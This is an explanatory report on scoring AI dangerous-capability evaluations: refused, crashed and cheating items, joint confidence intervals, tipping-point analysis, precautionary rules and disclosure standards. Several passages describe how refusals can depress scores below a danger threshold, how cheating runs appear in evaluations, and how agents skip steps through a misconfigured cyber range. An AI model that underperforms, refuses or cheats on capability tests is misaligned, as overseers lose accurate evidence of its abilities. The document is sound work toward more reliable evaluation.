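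The score also depends on the token budget. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts. With a limit of 50 million, the model would have solved the range in at most half of its attempts.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but it scored zero on Zero Energy. That zero is less informative than a low step count would be, because it doesn't show whether the model nearly succeeded or made no progress. An evaluator could give partial credit without planning a route in advance by recording which parts of the network the agent controlled at the end.

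Agents can also bypass steps. Help Net Security reports that a configuration error in Zero Energy let the models reach protected systems without first taking over the outer computers. On a range with numbered steps, a score based on the furthest step reached would give the agent credit for work it had skipped. Marking the skipped steps as failures would also be wrong, because the agent never needed to attempt them. The evaluator should record them as bypassed, and fix the error before using the range to measure the skills those steps test.

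## How should missing items, error bars and a danger threshold be combined?

After the reruns, the invented test has 62 correct answers, 32 wrong ones and 6 unresolved items. Depending on how the unresolved items are counted, the score could be anywhere from 62% to 68%. These worst-case bounds don't allow for the choice of scenarios, and a different set of ten could move the score by about 18 points in either direction. A confidence interval allows for that choice but not for the unresolved items.

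A confidence interval calculated after dropping the missing items therefore accounts for sampling error but not for the uncertainty those items create. The omission is most obvious in a large test. If the invented test had 10,000 independent items and 30% were still missing, dropping them would give a score of 64.3%, with a 95% interval of 63.2% to 65.4%. The worst-case bounds would still be 45% to 75%, so the result would not be firm evidence of a score above 60%, even though the whole confidence interval is above that level.

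### Adding sampling error to the bounds

An evaluator can cover both kinds of doubt by starting from the bounds and moving each one outwards to allow for sampling error. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, give this interval:

lower end = lower bound − C × standard error of the lower bound

upper end = upper bound + C × standard error of the upper bound

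The multiplier C takes the place of the usual 1.96. For a 95% interval, it is the number that satisfies

Φ(C + width ÷ larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here the width is the distance between the bounds, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For the invented test, with a correlation of 0.3 between items in a scenario and so a design effect of 3.7, the steps are:

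1. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 × 3.7 ÷ 100) = 9.3 points at the lower bound and √(0.68 × 0.32 × 3.7 ÷ 100) = 9.0 points at the upper bound.
2. The width divided by the larger standard error is 6 ÷ 9.3 = 0.64.
3. C is 1.74, because Φ(2.38) − Φ(−1.74) = 0.991 − 0.041 = 0.95.
4. The lower end is 62 − 1.74 × 9.3 = 45.8, and the upper end is 68 + 1.74 × 9.0 = 83.7.

The joint interval is about 46% to 84%. The bounds alone are entirely above the 60% threshold, but the joint interval contains it.

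C is smaller than 1.96 because the true score can't be close to both bounds when they are far apart. If the score is at the upper bound, the interval will almost never start above it, so the whole 5% risk of error can go to the interval ending below it. A one-sided risk of 5% corresponds to a multiplier of 1.645. C has this value for the original results, where the bounds were 30 points apart, and the joint interval is 29% to 89%. With no missing items, the bounds are equal and C is 1.96.

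Imbens and Manski's formula raises C gradually to 1.96 as the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero. Using 1.645 every time would be simpler, but they show that when few items are missing, the interval would be shorter than the one for a complete test and would contain the true score only about 90% of the time.

An evaluator could instead use an interval that contains the whole range between the true bounds 95% of the time. This interval extends 1.96 standard errors beyond each estimated bound, from 44% to 86%. Imbens and Manski say the choice depends on the application. A danger threshold applies to the model's score, not to the range, so the shorter interval suits this case better.

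Both intervals rely on approximations that work best in large samples, and there are only ten scenarios. Using a t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom in the formula, instead of the normal distribution, raises C to about 2.0 and widens the joint interval to about 43% to 86%. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's general result depends on an assumption they had not noticed, about how precisely the width can be estimated. This matters less for missing test items, because the width is then the missing share, and its sampling error shrinks to zero as the share does.

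The joint interval also depends on what the score should describe:

| What the score should describe | 95% joint interval | Position relative to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| These 100 items, if the model always answers them the same way | 62% to 68% | Above |
| All similar items in the same ten scenarios | 55% to 74% | Both sides |
| A very large number of similar scenarios | 46% to 84% | Both sides |

### Rule in, rule out or undetermined

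The evaluator can rule the capability in if the whole joint interval is above the threshold and rule it out if the whole interval is below. If the interval contains the threshold, she reports the result as "undetermined". This rule assumes that the test can support either conclusion, which an easy multiple-choice test may not.

The invented test's result is undetermined, as most results on a test of this size would be. With ten scenarios and six missing items, the lower bound would have to be at least about 75% to rule the capability in, and the upper bound no more than about 43% to rule it out. An evaluator who expects a score between those figures can tell in advance that the test is too small.

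An "undetermined" result describes the evidence correctly, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with which precautions. Manski argues, about science in general, that when the evidence fits several hypotheses, a decision-maker doesn't have to accept just one of them and can choose an action that is reasonable under all of them.

### Should an undetermined result trigger precautions?

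A precautionary rule clears a model only if an upper figure is below the threshold. The evaluator could use the upper worst-case bound, which is 68% in the invented test, or the upper end of the joint interval, which is 84%. The model in that test needs precautions under either choice. The evaluator would clear a model with bounds of 50% to 56% using the worst-case bound, but not using the joint interval, whose upper end is about 73%.

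The upper worst-case bound is easy to compute, and a model can't lower it by refusing more items. But it makes no allowance for luck in the choice of scenarios. The upper end of the joint interval does allow for it, at the price of many false alarms. The following figures are for a test with ten scenarios and no missing items:

| The evaluator clears a model if | Chance of clearing a model with a true score of 70% | Chance of restricting a model with a true score of 50% |
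|---|---|---|
| The upper worst-case bound is below 60% | 13% | 15% |
| The upper end of the joint interval is below 60% | Under 1% | 81% |

The better rule depends on how much harm each error does. Manski criticises the convention in medical trials of allowing a 5% chance of one error and a 10% to 20% chance of the other, because it ignores those harms. He prefers to measure regret, which is the chance of a wrong decision multiplied by the loss it causes. He then chooses the rule with the smallest maximum regret (the minimax-regret criterion).

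With the worst-case bound, the greatest regret is 13% of the harm from missing a dangerous model, provided that a miss does more harm than a needless restriction. With the joint interval, it is 81% of the harm from a needless restriction. The joint interval is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about six times as harmful as a needless restriction. That seems likely for biological weapons, where a miss could lead to many deaths. It is less obvious for a minor cyber skill that defenders also need.

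Minimax regret can favour a different decision from maximin, the rule of preparing for the worst case. Suppose that a dangerous model released without precautions causes a loss of 100. Precautions reduce that harm to 60 but add a loss of 30 of their own, so the total loss with them is 90 if the model is dangerous and 30 if it is safe. Maximin favours the precautions because their worst loss is 90 instead of 100. Minimax regret rejects them because taking them needlessly adds 30 to the loss, while omitting them when they are needed adds only 10. If the precautions reduced the harm to 10, both rules would favour them, so a precautionary rule is easier to defend when the precautions work well.

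The opposite approach is to require precautions only when the lower end of the joint interval is above the threshold. It protects users from restrictions based on weak evidence, and it may suit a regulator who must prove a case before limiting a product. Its main drawback is that it rewards poor testing. These are the 95% intervals for two complete tests with ten items per scenario:

| Model's score | 10 scenarios | 100 scenarios |
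|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% to 69% | 44% to 56% |
| 70% | 53% to 87% | 65% to 75% |

If precautions depend on the lower end, a developer whose model scores 70% can avoid them by running the small test. Refusals have the same effect. A model that could solve 80% of the items, but refuses three in ten regardless of difficulty, has a lower bound of 56% and would stay below the threshold however large the test. If precautions depend on the upper end, the developer of the model that scores 50% has to run the larger test to avoid precautions, and has a reason to obtain answers to the refused items.

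That incentive is a strong reason to act on the upper end when the developer runs the test, because the developer can pay for more scenarios and provide a helpful-only model. It is a weaker reason when an outside group has only a few days of limited access. The group would then clear almost no models, and its results would depend more on its access than on the models.

Manski shows that when a planner can't tell which of two medical treatments is better, the minimax-regret choice is to give each to part of the population. A developer could similarly take a partial precaution by releasing a model to some users first. But Manski's result assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, and a single malicious user could harm people who have never used the model. A staged release therefore makes more sense if the developer chooses early users for their trustworthiness rather than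 at random.

### Tipping points

Clinical researchers often use a tipping-point analysis to report how wrong their assumption about missing data would have to be to change the conclusion. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes its use in two trials, evoke and evoke+. The researchers filled in the missing results statistically, then added penalties to those values until the main conclusion changed. Regulators often request such analyses, according to Ding and Abellan (2022). One such analysis influenced a 2012 vote by advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration against approving rivaroxaban for patients with acute coronary syndrome. The agency's reviewers had found that a departure from the usual assumption about patients who left the trial would make the benefit statistically insignificant.

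*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* presents the method as bounds that a researcher inverts. Instead of assuming a range for the missing results and calculating the conclusion, the researcher starts from the point where the conclusion changes and solves for the missing results. In the original invented test, the equation is

0.45 + 0.30g = 0.60

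so g, the success rate on the missing items, is 50%, compared with 64.3% on the items the model answered.

The bounds show only that both verdicts are possible, whereas the tipping point lets readers judge whether the model would do 14 points worse on the missing items than on the others. In the earlier example with mild and hazardous scenarios, the success rates within each group imply 13 successes among the 30 missing items, two fewer than the 15 needed to reach 60%, so a score below that threshold is plausible.

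*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* uses a similar plausibility check on simulated data from patient questionnaires. The estimated benefit of a treatment disappeared if treated patients who did not reply were 7.2 points worse off than predicted. Known differences between patients who replied and those who did not corresponded to 4 to 6 points, so the paper places 7.2 at the boundary of what is clinically plausible.

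The same simulation had an earlier tipping point, at 4.7 points, where the confidence interval began to include zero. An evaluator should likewise find both the point where the score reaches the danger threshold and the point where its interval does, because the first alone would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the invented test had 400 scenarios with the original proportions of correct, wrong and missing items. The score would fall to 60% if the success rate on the missing items were 50%, but its 95% interval would already reach 60% at a success rate of 58%. With only ten scenarios, the interval includes 60% even if the model solves all 30 missing items, because the score of 75% minus a margin of 16 points is 59%.

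The evoke trials used two-way analyses, which vary two assumptions at once. An evaluator can likewise vary how many refused items and how many unresolved items the model would have solved. If it would have solved 3 of the 10 unresolved items, it would need 12 of the 20 refused ones to reach the threshold. If it would have solved 7, it would need only 8. A reader who thinks refusals hide ability but crashes do not can then choose the combination that fits that view.

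Tipping-point analysis can also compare a conventional scoring rule with other assumptions. Researchers studying programmes to quit smoking often count anyone who doesn't report back as a smoker, much as evaluators mark refusals wrong. *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data* (Jackson, White and colleagues, 2014) treated this as one assumption in a wider range. In two trials, the size and statistical significance of the results changed considerably under quite extreme assumptions.

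The analysis has to measure the same thing throughout. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) cites advice that sensitivity analyses should keep the same target as the main analysis while exploring a wide range of assumptions. An evaluator who starts counting refusals as safe behaviour partway through is now measuring deployed behaviour instead of underlying capability, so the new score can't be used to check the old one.

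### Which is worth more, a rerun or a new scenario?

An evaluator with an undetermined result and some money left can compare how much each option would narrow the joint interval. For the invented test, assume that resolving all the missing items would bring the score to 65%:

| | Interval now | With twice as many scenarios | With every missing item resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original results, 30 missing | 29% to 89% | 34% to 85% | 47% to 83% |
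| After the reruns, 6 missing | 46% to 84% | 51% to 79% | 47% to 83% |

At the start, resolving the missing items narrows the interval by 24 points, while doubling the number of scenarios narrows it by only 9. After the reruns, the six items still missing barely affect its width, so adding new scenarios is a better use of effort.

The priority can change again as the test grows. If 6% of items stay missing and the bounds remain 62% to 68%, the lower bound is only 2 points above the 60% threshold, so the evaluator needs about 590 scenarios before the lower end of the interval rises above it. If she resolves the missing items as she goes and the score is 65%, about 130 scenarios are enough. If she also writes only one item per scenario, she needs about 350 scenarios instead of 130, but only 350 items instead of 1,300. That costs less if items are expensive to grade, but more if each scenario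 needs its own practice network.

Rerunning every item is usually easier than either option, but it removes only the variation between runs. In Miller's example, that variation makes up two thirds of a single item's variance. If the same were true of the invented test, unlimited reruns would reduce its standard error only from 9.3 points to about 8.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios.

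Miller also warns against lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to reduce the number of reruns needed. This makes answers more consistent but can change the score. In one of his examples, a true/false test, it raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. If the threshold were 70%, a model could then score above it in testing but below it in ordinary use.

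### Why fix the rules before seeing the results?

An evaluator who chooses the rules after seeing the original results can obtain almost any verdict. Dropping the missing items puts the score above the threshold, marking them wrong puts it below, and using the joint interval leaves the verdict undetermined. There is a reasonable argument for each choice, so a reader can't tell whether she chose the rule for its merits or for its result, and she may not be sure herself.

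Evaluators also need a rule for when to collect more data. Suppose a model's true score is exactly 60% and no items are missing. A 95% interval computed once will wrongly exclude 60% about 5% of the time. If the evaluator adds scenarios in five equal batches, checks the interval after each batch and stops as soon as it excludes 60%, she will be wrong about 14% of the time. To keep the overall error rate at about 5%, she can either fix the number of scenarios in advance or use a wider interval, of about 98.4%, at each of the five checks.

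Before the test starts, the evaluator should therefore write down:

- the threshold, and whether the score describes these items or a wider set
- how she will treat each kind of missing item
- how she will group items into clusters, and which correlation she will assume if the results can't supply one
- when she will rerun items or add scenarios, and when she will stop
- what the developer will do if the result is undetermined

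McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state which results would have changed their conclusion, and register this publicly or with a credible third party before the test. In their sample text, a developer tells the UK and US government institutes in advance that it will move a model to a higher risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. These include the model scoring above the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and improving novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

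Rules like this also need a provision for undetermined results. If two of the five conditions hold, two fail, and one is undetermined, the verdict depends on how the developer counts the last one.

A rule fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong, for example if the evaluator discovers that a filter blocked a third of the items without notice. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to change a registered interpretation when new facts emerge, as long as they say so openly. The evaluator can then publish the verdict under both the old and new rules.

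## What do reporting standards ask for, and what do published reports disclose?

Rules fixed in advance help outside readers only if the published report includes the numbers needed to apply them. For the invented test, readers would need the counts of correct, wrong, refused and unresolved items, and to know which items share a scenario. STREAM and the International Network's guidance both ask for safeguard settings and error bars, but neither prescribes worst-case bounds, clustered standard errors or a scoring rule for refused items.

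### What STREAM asks for

STREAM is the August 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement and usually a further one for full credit, and a reviewer awards one point, half a point or nothing for each. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a refusal count it published elsewhere. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer that counts every refusal as a wrong answer can still get full credit if it explains what it did.

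| Kind of item | What STREAM asks for | What its checklist leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Active safeguards, attempts to get around them, and how far refusals affected the test | How to score the refusals |
| Unresolved | How the evaluator handled ambiguous questions and disagreements between graders | Crashed runs, time-outs and cheating |
| Dependent | The number of items, the number of runs and an error bar | Whether the error bar allows for clusters |

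STREAM suggests giving the number of refused items where it applies, but only for full credit, so a report can meet the minimum by listing its safeguards without mentioning refusals. In STREAM's own sample text, an imaginary developer observed "a high refusal rate" on one test and spent another 12 person-hours finding ways around the safeguards. The text doesn't give the refusal rate or the number of refusals that remained afterwards.

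Another criterion is that developers should flag scoring details that readers would not expect and that could affect the results. Marking refusals as wrong answers seems to qualify, although STREAM's examples concern other choices, such as giving some questions more weight.

STREAM lets the evaluator choose the type of error bar. Its sample text gives a model's mean score as 47.3% over 10 runs of the whole test, with a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5% and a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, almost the same as the sample interval's margin of 5.2. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs.

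The choice of questions could matter much more. On a test of 48 independent questions, it could move the score by as much as 14 points in either direction. A report should therefore state which kind of variation its error bar covers.

### The International Network's guidance

In July 2026, the International Network published guidance for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. The Network acknowledges that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals, and recommends analysing the logs to limit the problem. It also says evaluators should sort the failures they find into categories and keep the full record of each run, including the grader model's output. An evaluator who does this has most of the information needed to publish a count of refusals.

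The guidance also allows evaluators to adjust their prompts to reduce refusals, provided that they do this on different items from those in the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the test for tuning the prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final score. (The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of items matters more.)

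Following this advice on a small test leaves few items for the final score. The invented test would have 20 to 30. If the evaluator kept three whole scenarios, or 30 items, and the correlation within scenarios was 0.3, those items would give only about as much information as eight independent ones.

When items are dependent, it is safer to assign each whole scenario to either tuning or final scoring. Splitting each scenario between the two would keep all ten in the final set, but the Network wants the sets to contain completely separate data, and two questions about the same scenario are not really separate. A prompt that she tuned on one question may work unusually well on the other, which would make the score too high.

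The Network accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent of confidence intervals) as measures of uncertainty. It comes closest to addressing dependence between items when it says that more diverse items reduce the risk of shared quirks affecting the results.

### NIST's draft and the EU Code of Practice

NIST released a draft of its own guidance, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until March 31. The International Network's guidance still linked to the draft in July.

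One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), describes several practices that would help with missing and dependent items. The draft advises evaluators to consider publishing the result of each item alongside the overall score, and treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. It also separates the variation in a model's answers from the variation due to the choice of items. (A companion NIST publication, AI 800-3, offers statistical models for estimating both.)

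Item-level results would be more useful to readers than a compulsory scoring rule. A reader with a file that lists each item's scenario and result can drop the refusals, count them as wrong, compute bounds or allow for clustering. The file can identify items by number, so it need not contain the questions.

Researchers at Princeton University also want evaluators to report how much each item's result varies between runs. An agent that fails the same tasks every time and an agent that fails different ones can have the same score, but only the first agent's developer can tell which tasks to fix. In a study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times. They also found that faulty answer keys distorted their estimates of how well agents predict their own success. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from one benchmark, those estimates improved for almost every agent. Evaluators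 who exclude faulty items should therefore report how many they removed, even if the average score hardly changes.

According to the International Network, the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter). Internal validity generally means that a result reflects what the test was meant to measure and not a flaw in the test. A score lowered by unnoticed refusals lacks internal validity as a measure of underlying capability. Another evaluator also can't reproduce the score without knowing how the first one treated missing items. These requirements are a good argument for disclosing refusals, but they are general enough for developers to disagree about how much they must disclose.

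*FUSE*, a research framework rather than a reporting standard, gives more specific advice. It recommends that benchmark designers publish the share of empty responses, separate explicit refusals from answers that went missing without explanation, and compute error bars by resampling both scenarios and questions. For models with many empty responses, it advises reading the scores alongside their bounds. These recommendations cover refused, unresolved and dependent items, and a developer could adopt them without changing the test.

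### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports with STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4, and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three appeared before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so other developers probably disclosed less.

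For most of the tests, two analysts separately checked the report against each criterion. All three authors then discussed the ratings and sent them to the companies for comment. All three had also helped write STREAM, so they are well placed to apply it but are not independent judges of whether its criteria are the right ones.

| Model report and test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3, laboratory protocol questions | 11 of 20 |
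| o3, long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4, best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-documented test | 5 of 19 |

The denominators differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. For example, a test with automated grading has no human graders to describe. Dropping these criteria is reasonable because whether they apply depends on the test's format, not on the quality of the report.

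Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues count, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one of the three reports. No report met any of the other seven, which include giving an example question, describing in full how the evaluator drew out the model's abilities, and stating which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

All three developers used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for it. However, the Gemini report left out the human experts' scores, which the other two included.

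The paper's discussion does not single out refusals. Even with a rating on the relevant criterion, readers could not tell whether a developer had counted refusals, because a report can partly meet that criterion just by describing its safeguards and any attempts to bypass them.

The number of questions is useful even when a report gives no error bar. Anthropic reports that its private test of bioweapons knowledge has 33 questions, so each is worth about 3 percentage points. If the model had refused five, the worst-case bounds would be 15 points apart. If the questions are independent, the 95% margin of error could be as large as 17 points. Reed and colleagues list the number of questions among the details that developers could often add just by looking up the original benchmark.

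Readers also need to know the scoring method. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score of 59% on the virology test, where the model had to choose one answer per question. When SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who did not know which format OpenAI had used could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

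These results cover only three reports from a few months of 2025. Reed and colleagues have the impression that model reports have become more detailed over time, and recommend repeating the comparison on newer reports.

### What do evaluators disclose in 2026?

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 warns of "refusal-based underperformance" on several biological tests. Readers can infer that those scores are probably too low, but to work out how large the error could be, they would also need the number of refused items on each test. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports a refusal rate, but it comes from a test of safeguards, so it doesn't show how many items refusals removed from a capability test.

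Evaluators outside the companies also differ in what they disclose:

| Evaluation | Missing results | Denominator | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive | Token budget given; refusals counted on a separate set of tasks | 285 challenges | Standard error |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro on CTF-Archive | Imputed; number attempted not stated | 285 challenges | Not stated |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks | Cheating runs scored in three ways | 228 tasks | 95% interval for two of the three results |

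METR's report is the most useful of these for judging how missing results affect the conclusion, because it gives a result for each way of treating cheating. CAISI's imputed score is the least useful.

*DISCERN* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific research rather than dangerous capabilities, shows how to report results for a model that refuses many tasks. Anthropic's Fable answered 108 of the 181 tasks (59.7%) in the first two of the benchmark's three levels. *DISCERN* reports this coverage figure with the model's score on the tasks it answered, and gives no overall score for the model. With 73 tasks missing, the worst-case bounds on its score for those two levels would be about 40 percentage points wide.

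A count of refused tasks may also not be enough on its own. The refused tasks in *DISCERN* cluster by subject and type of analysis, and difficulty alone doesn't explain which were refused. All eight comparison models got perfect scores on four of the tasks that Fable refused, so marking those four wrong would probably record an inability that Fable doesn't have. If refused tasks are closely related, the model might have passed or failed nearly all of them, which makes the ends of the worst-case range more plausible than they would be for 73 unrelated tasks. Reports should therefore give refusals by group where they can.

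### Why do reports leave the counts out?

Developers have several reasons to keep their reports short. A detailed account of a biological test might help someone make a weapon, and a description of how testers got around a safeguard might help others get around it too. Published questions could enter the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores. Developers may also want to protect commercially valuable methods. As McCaslin and colleagues note, teams often test models under intense time pressure before a release.

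These are good reasons to withhold questions and methods, but not total counts. Reporting that a model refused 20 of 100 items reveals no pathogen or question, and it takes little space. Weidener and colleagues account for all 13,395 planned trials in their benchmark in one sentence: they lost six trials to time-outs, across three models and two prompts, and found no systematic pattern. Finding refusals that don't look like refusals takes more work, because someone has to read transcripts or check a judge model. A developer without time for this could at least publish the number of refusals its software detected and say that it did not look for others.

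Publishing refusals by subject is riskier than publishing only the total. If a report shows that the model refused 90% of questions about one kind of attack but only 5% about another, attackers can learn where the safeguards are weakest. The developer can avoid this by numbering the subjects instead of naming them, but readers then can't judge whether the gaps fall in the most dangerous areas.

STREAM lets developers disclose sensitive details confidentially to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that party in the model report. A developer that does this loses no credit for leaving the details out. If the third party confirms only that the test was rigorous, readers have to trust its judgement and still can't compute bounds.

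*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives a more informative example, in which a hypothetical developer claims, based on 2,400 prompts, that a model remains below a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A confidential panel receives all the prompts, the score on each one, the judge model's instructions and the reasons for the threshold. The panel notes that the judge model disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that the developer did not allow for this when comparing the result with the threshold.

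If the same error rate holds for the whole test, about 192 of the 2,400 grades are wrong. The score would be off by 8 points if all the errors went in the same direction, and by less if some cancelled out. A reader who learns this from the panel can widen the bounds accordingly without seeing any of the prompts.

### The invented test in one table

A short report could give readers everything they need to know about the invented test. It would need to include the table below, the 60% threshold for underlying capability, the safeguard settings, the number of runs per item (one), and the helpful-only version's result on the 70 answered items (44 correct, versus 45 for the released model).

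In the table, scenarios 1 to 5 are mild and 6 to 10 are hazardous. Figures in brackets show how many refused items the helpful-only version solved and how many faulty runs succeeded when repeated.

| Scenario | Correct | Wrong | Refused (solved by helpful-only version) | Technical fault (solved on rerun) | Disputed grade | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
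| 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 (2) | 2 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 (4) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 (3) | 1 (1) | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 3 (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 | 2 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 25 | 20 (14) | 4 (3) | 3 | 3 |

Readers can recompute the earlier scores from the totals, including the 64.3% with the missing items dropped (45 ÷ 70) and the bounds of 62% and 68% after the reruns.

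A reader who doesn't trust the helpful-only version can accept the reruns but treat the refused items as unknown, which gives a range of 48% to 74%. For deployed behaviour, refusals count as no answer, so the model would answer 48% to 54% of the items correctly, although the 60% threshold was not set for that measure.

With the rows, a reader can also account for dependence between items without assuming a correlation. The clustered standard error is 9.4 points at the lower bound of 62% and 9.5 points at the upper bound of 68%, which counts the six unresolved items as successes. Imbens and Manski's formula then gives a joint interval of 46% to 84%, the same as the interval calculated earlier from an assumed correlation of 0.3.

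The breakdown can also reveal a bad assumption about the refusals. In the hazardous scenarios, the released model solved 9 of the 25 items it answered (36%), but the helpful-only version solved 11 of the 17 items the released model had refused (65%). Assuming that the missing items in each group would be solved at the same rate as the answered ones gave a score of 58%, below the threshold. That was too low, because the model could answer most of the questions it had refused in the hazardous scenarios.
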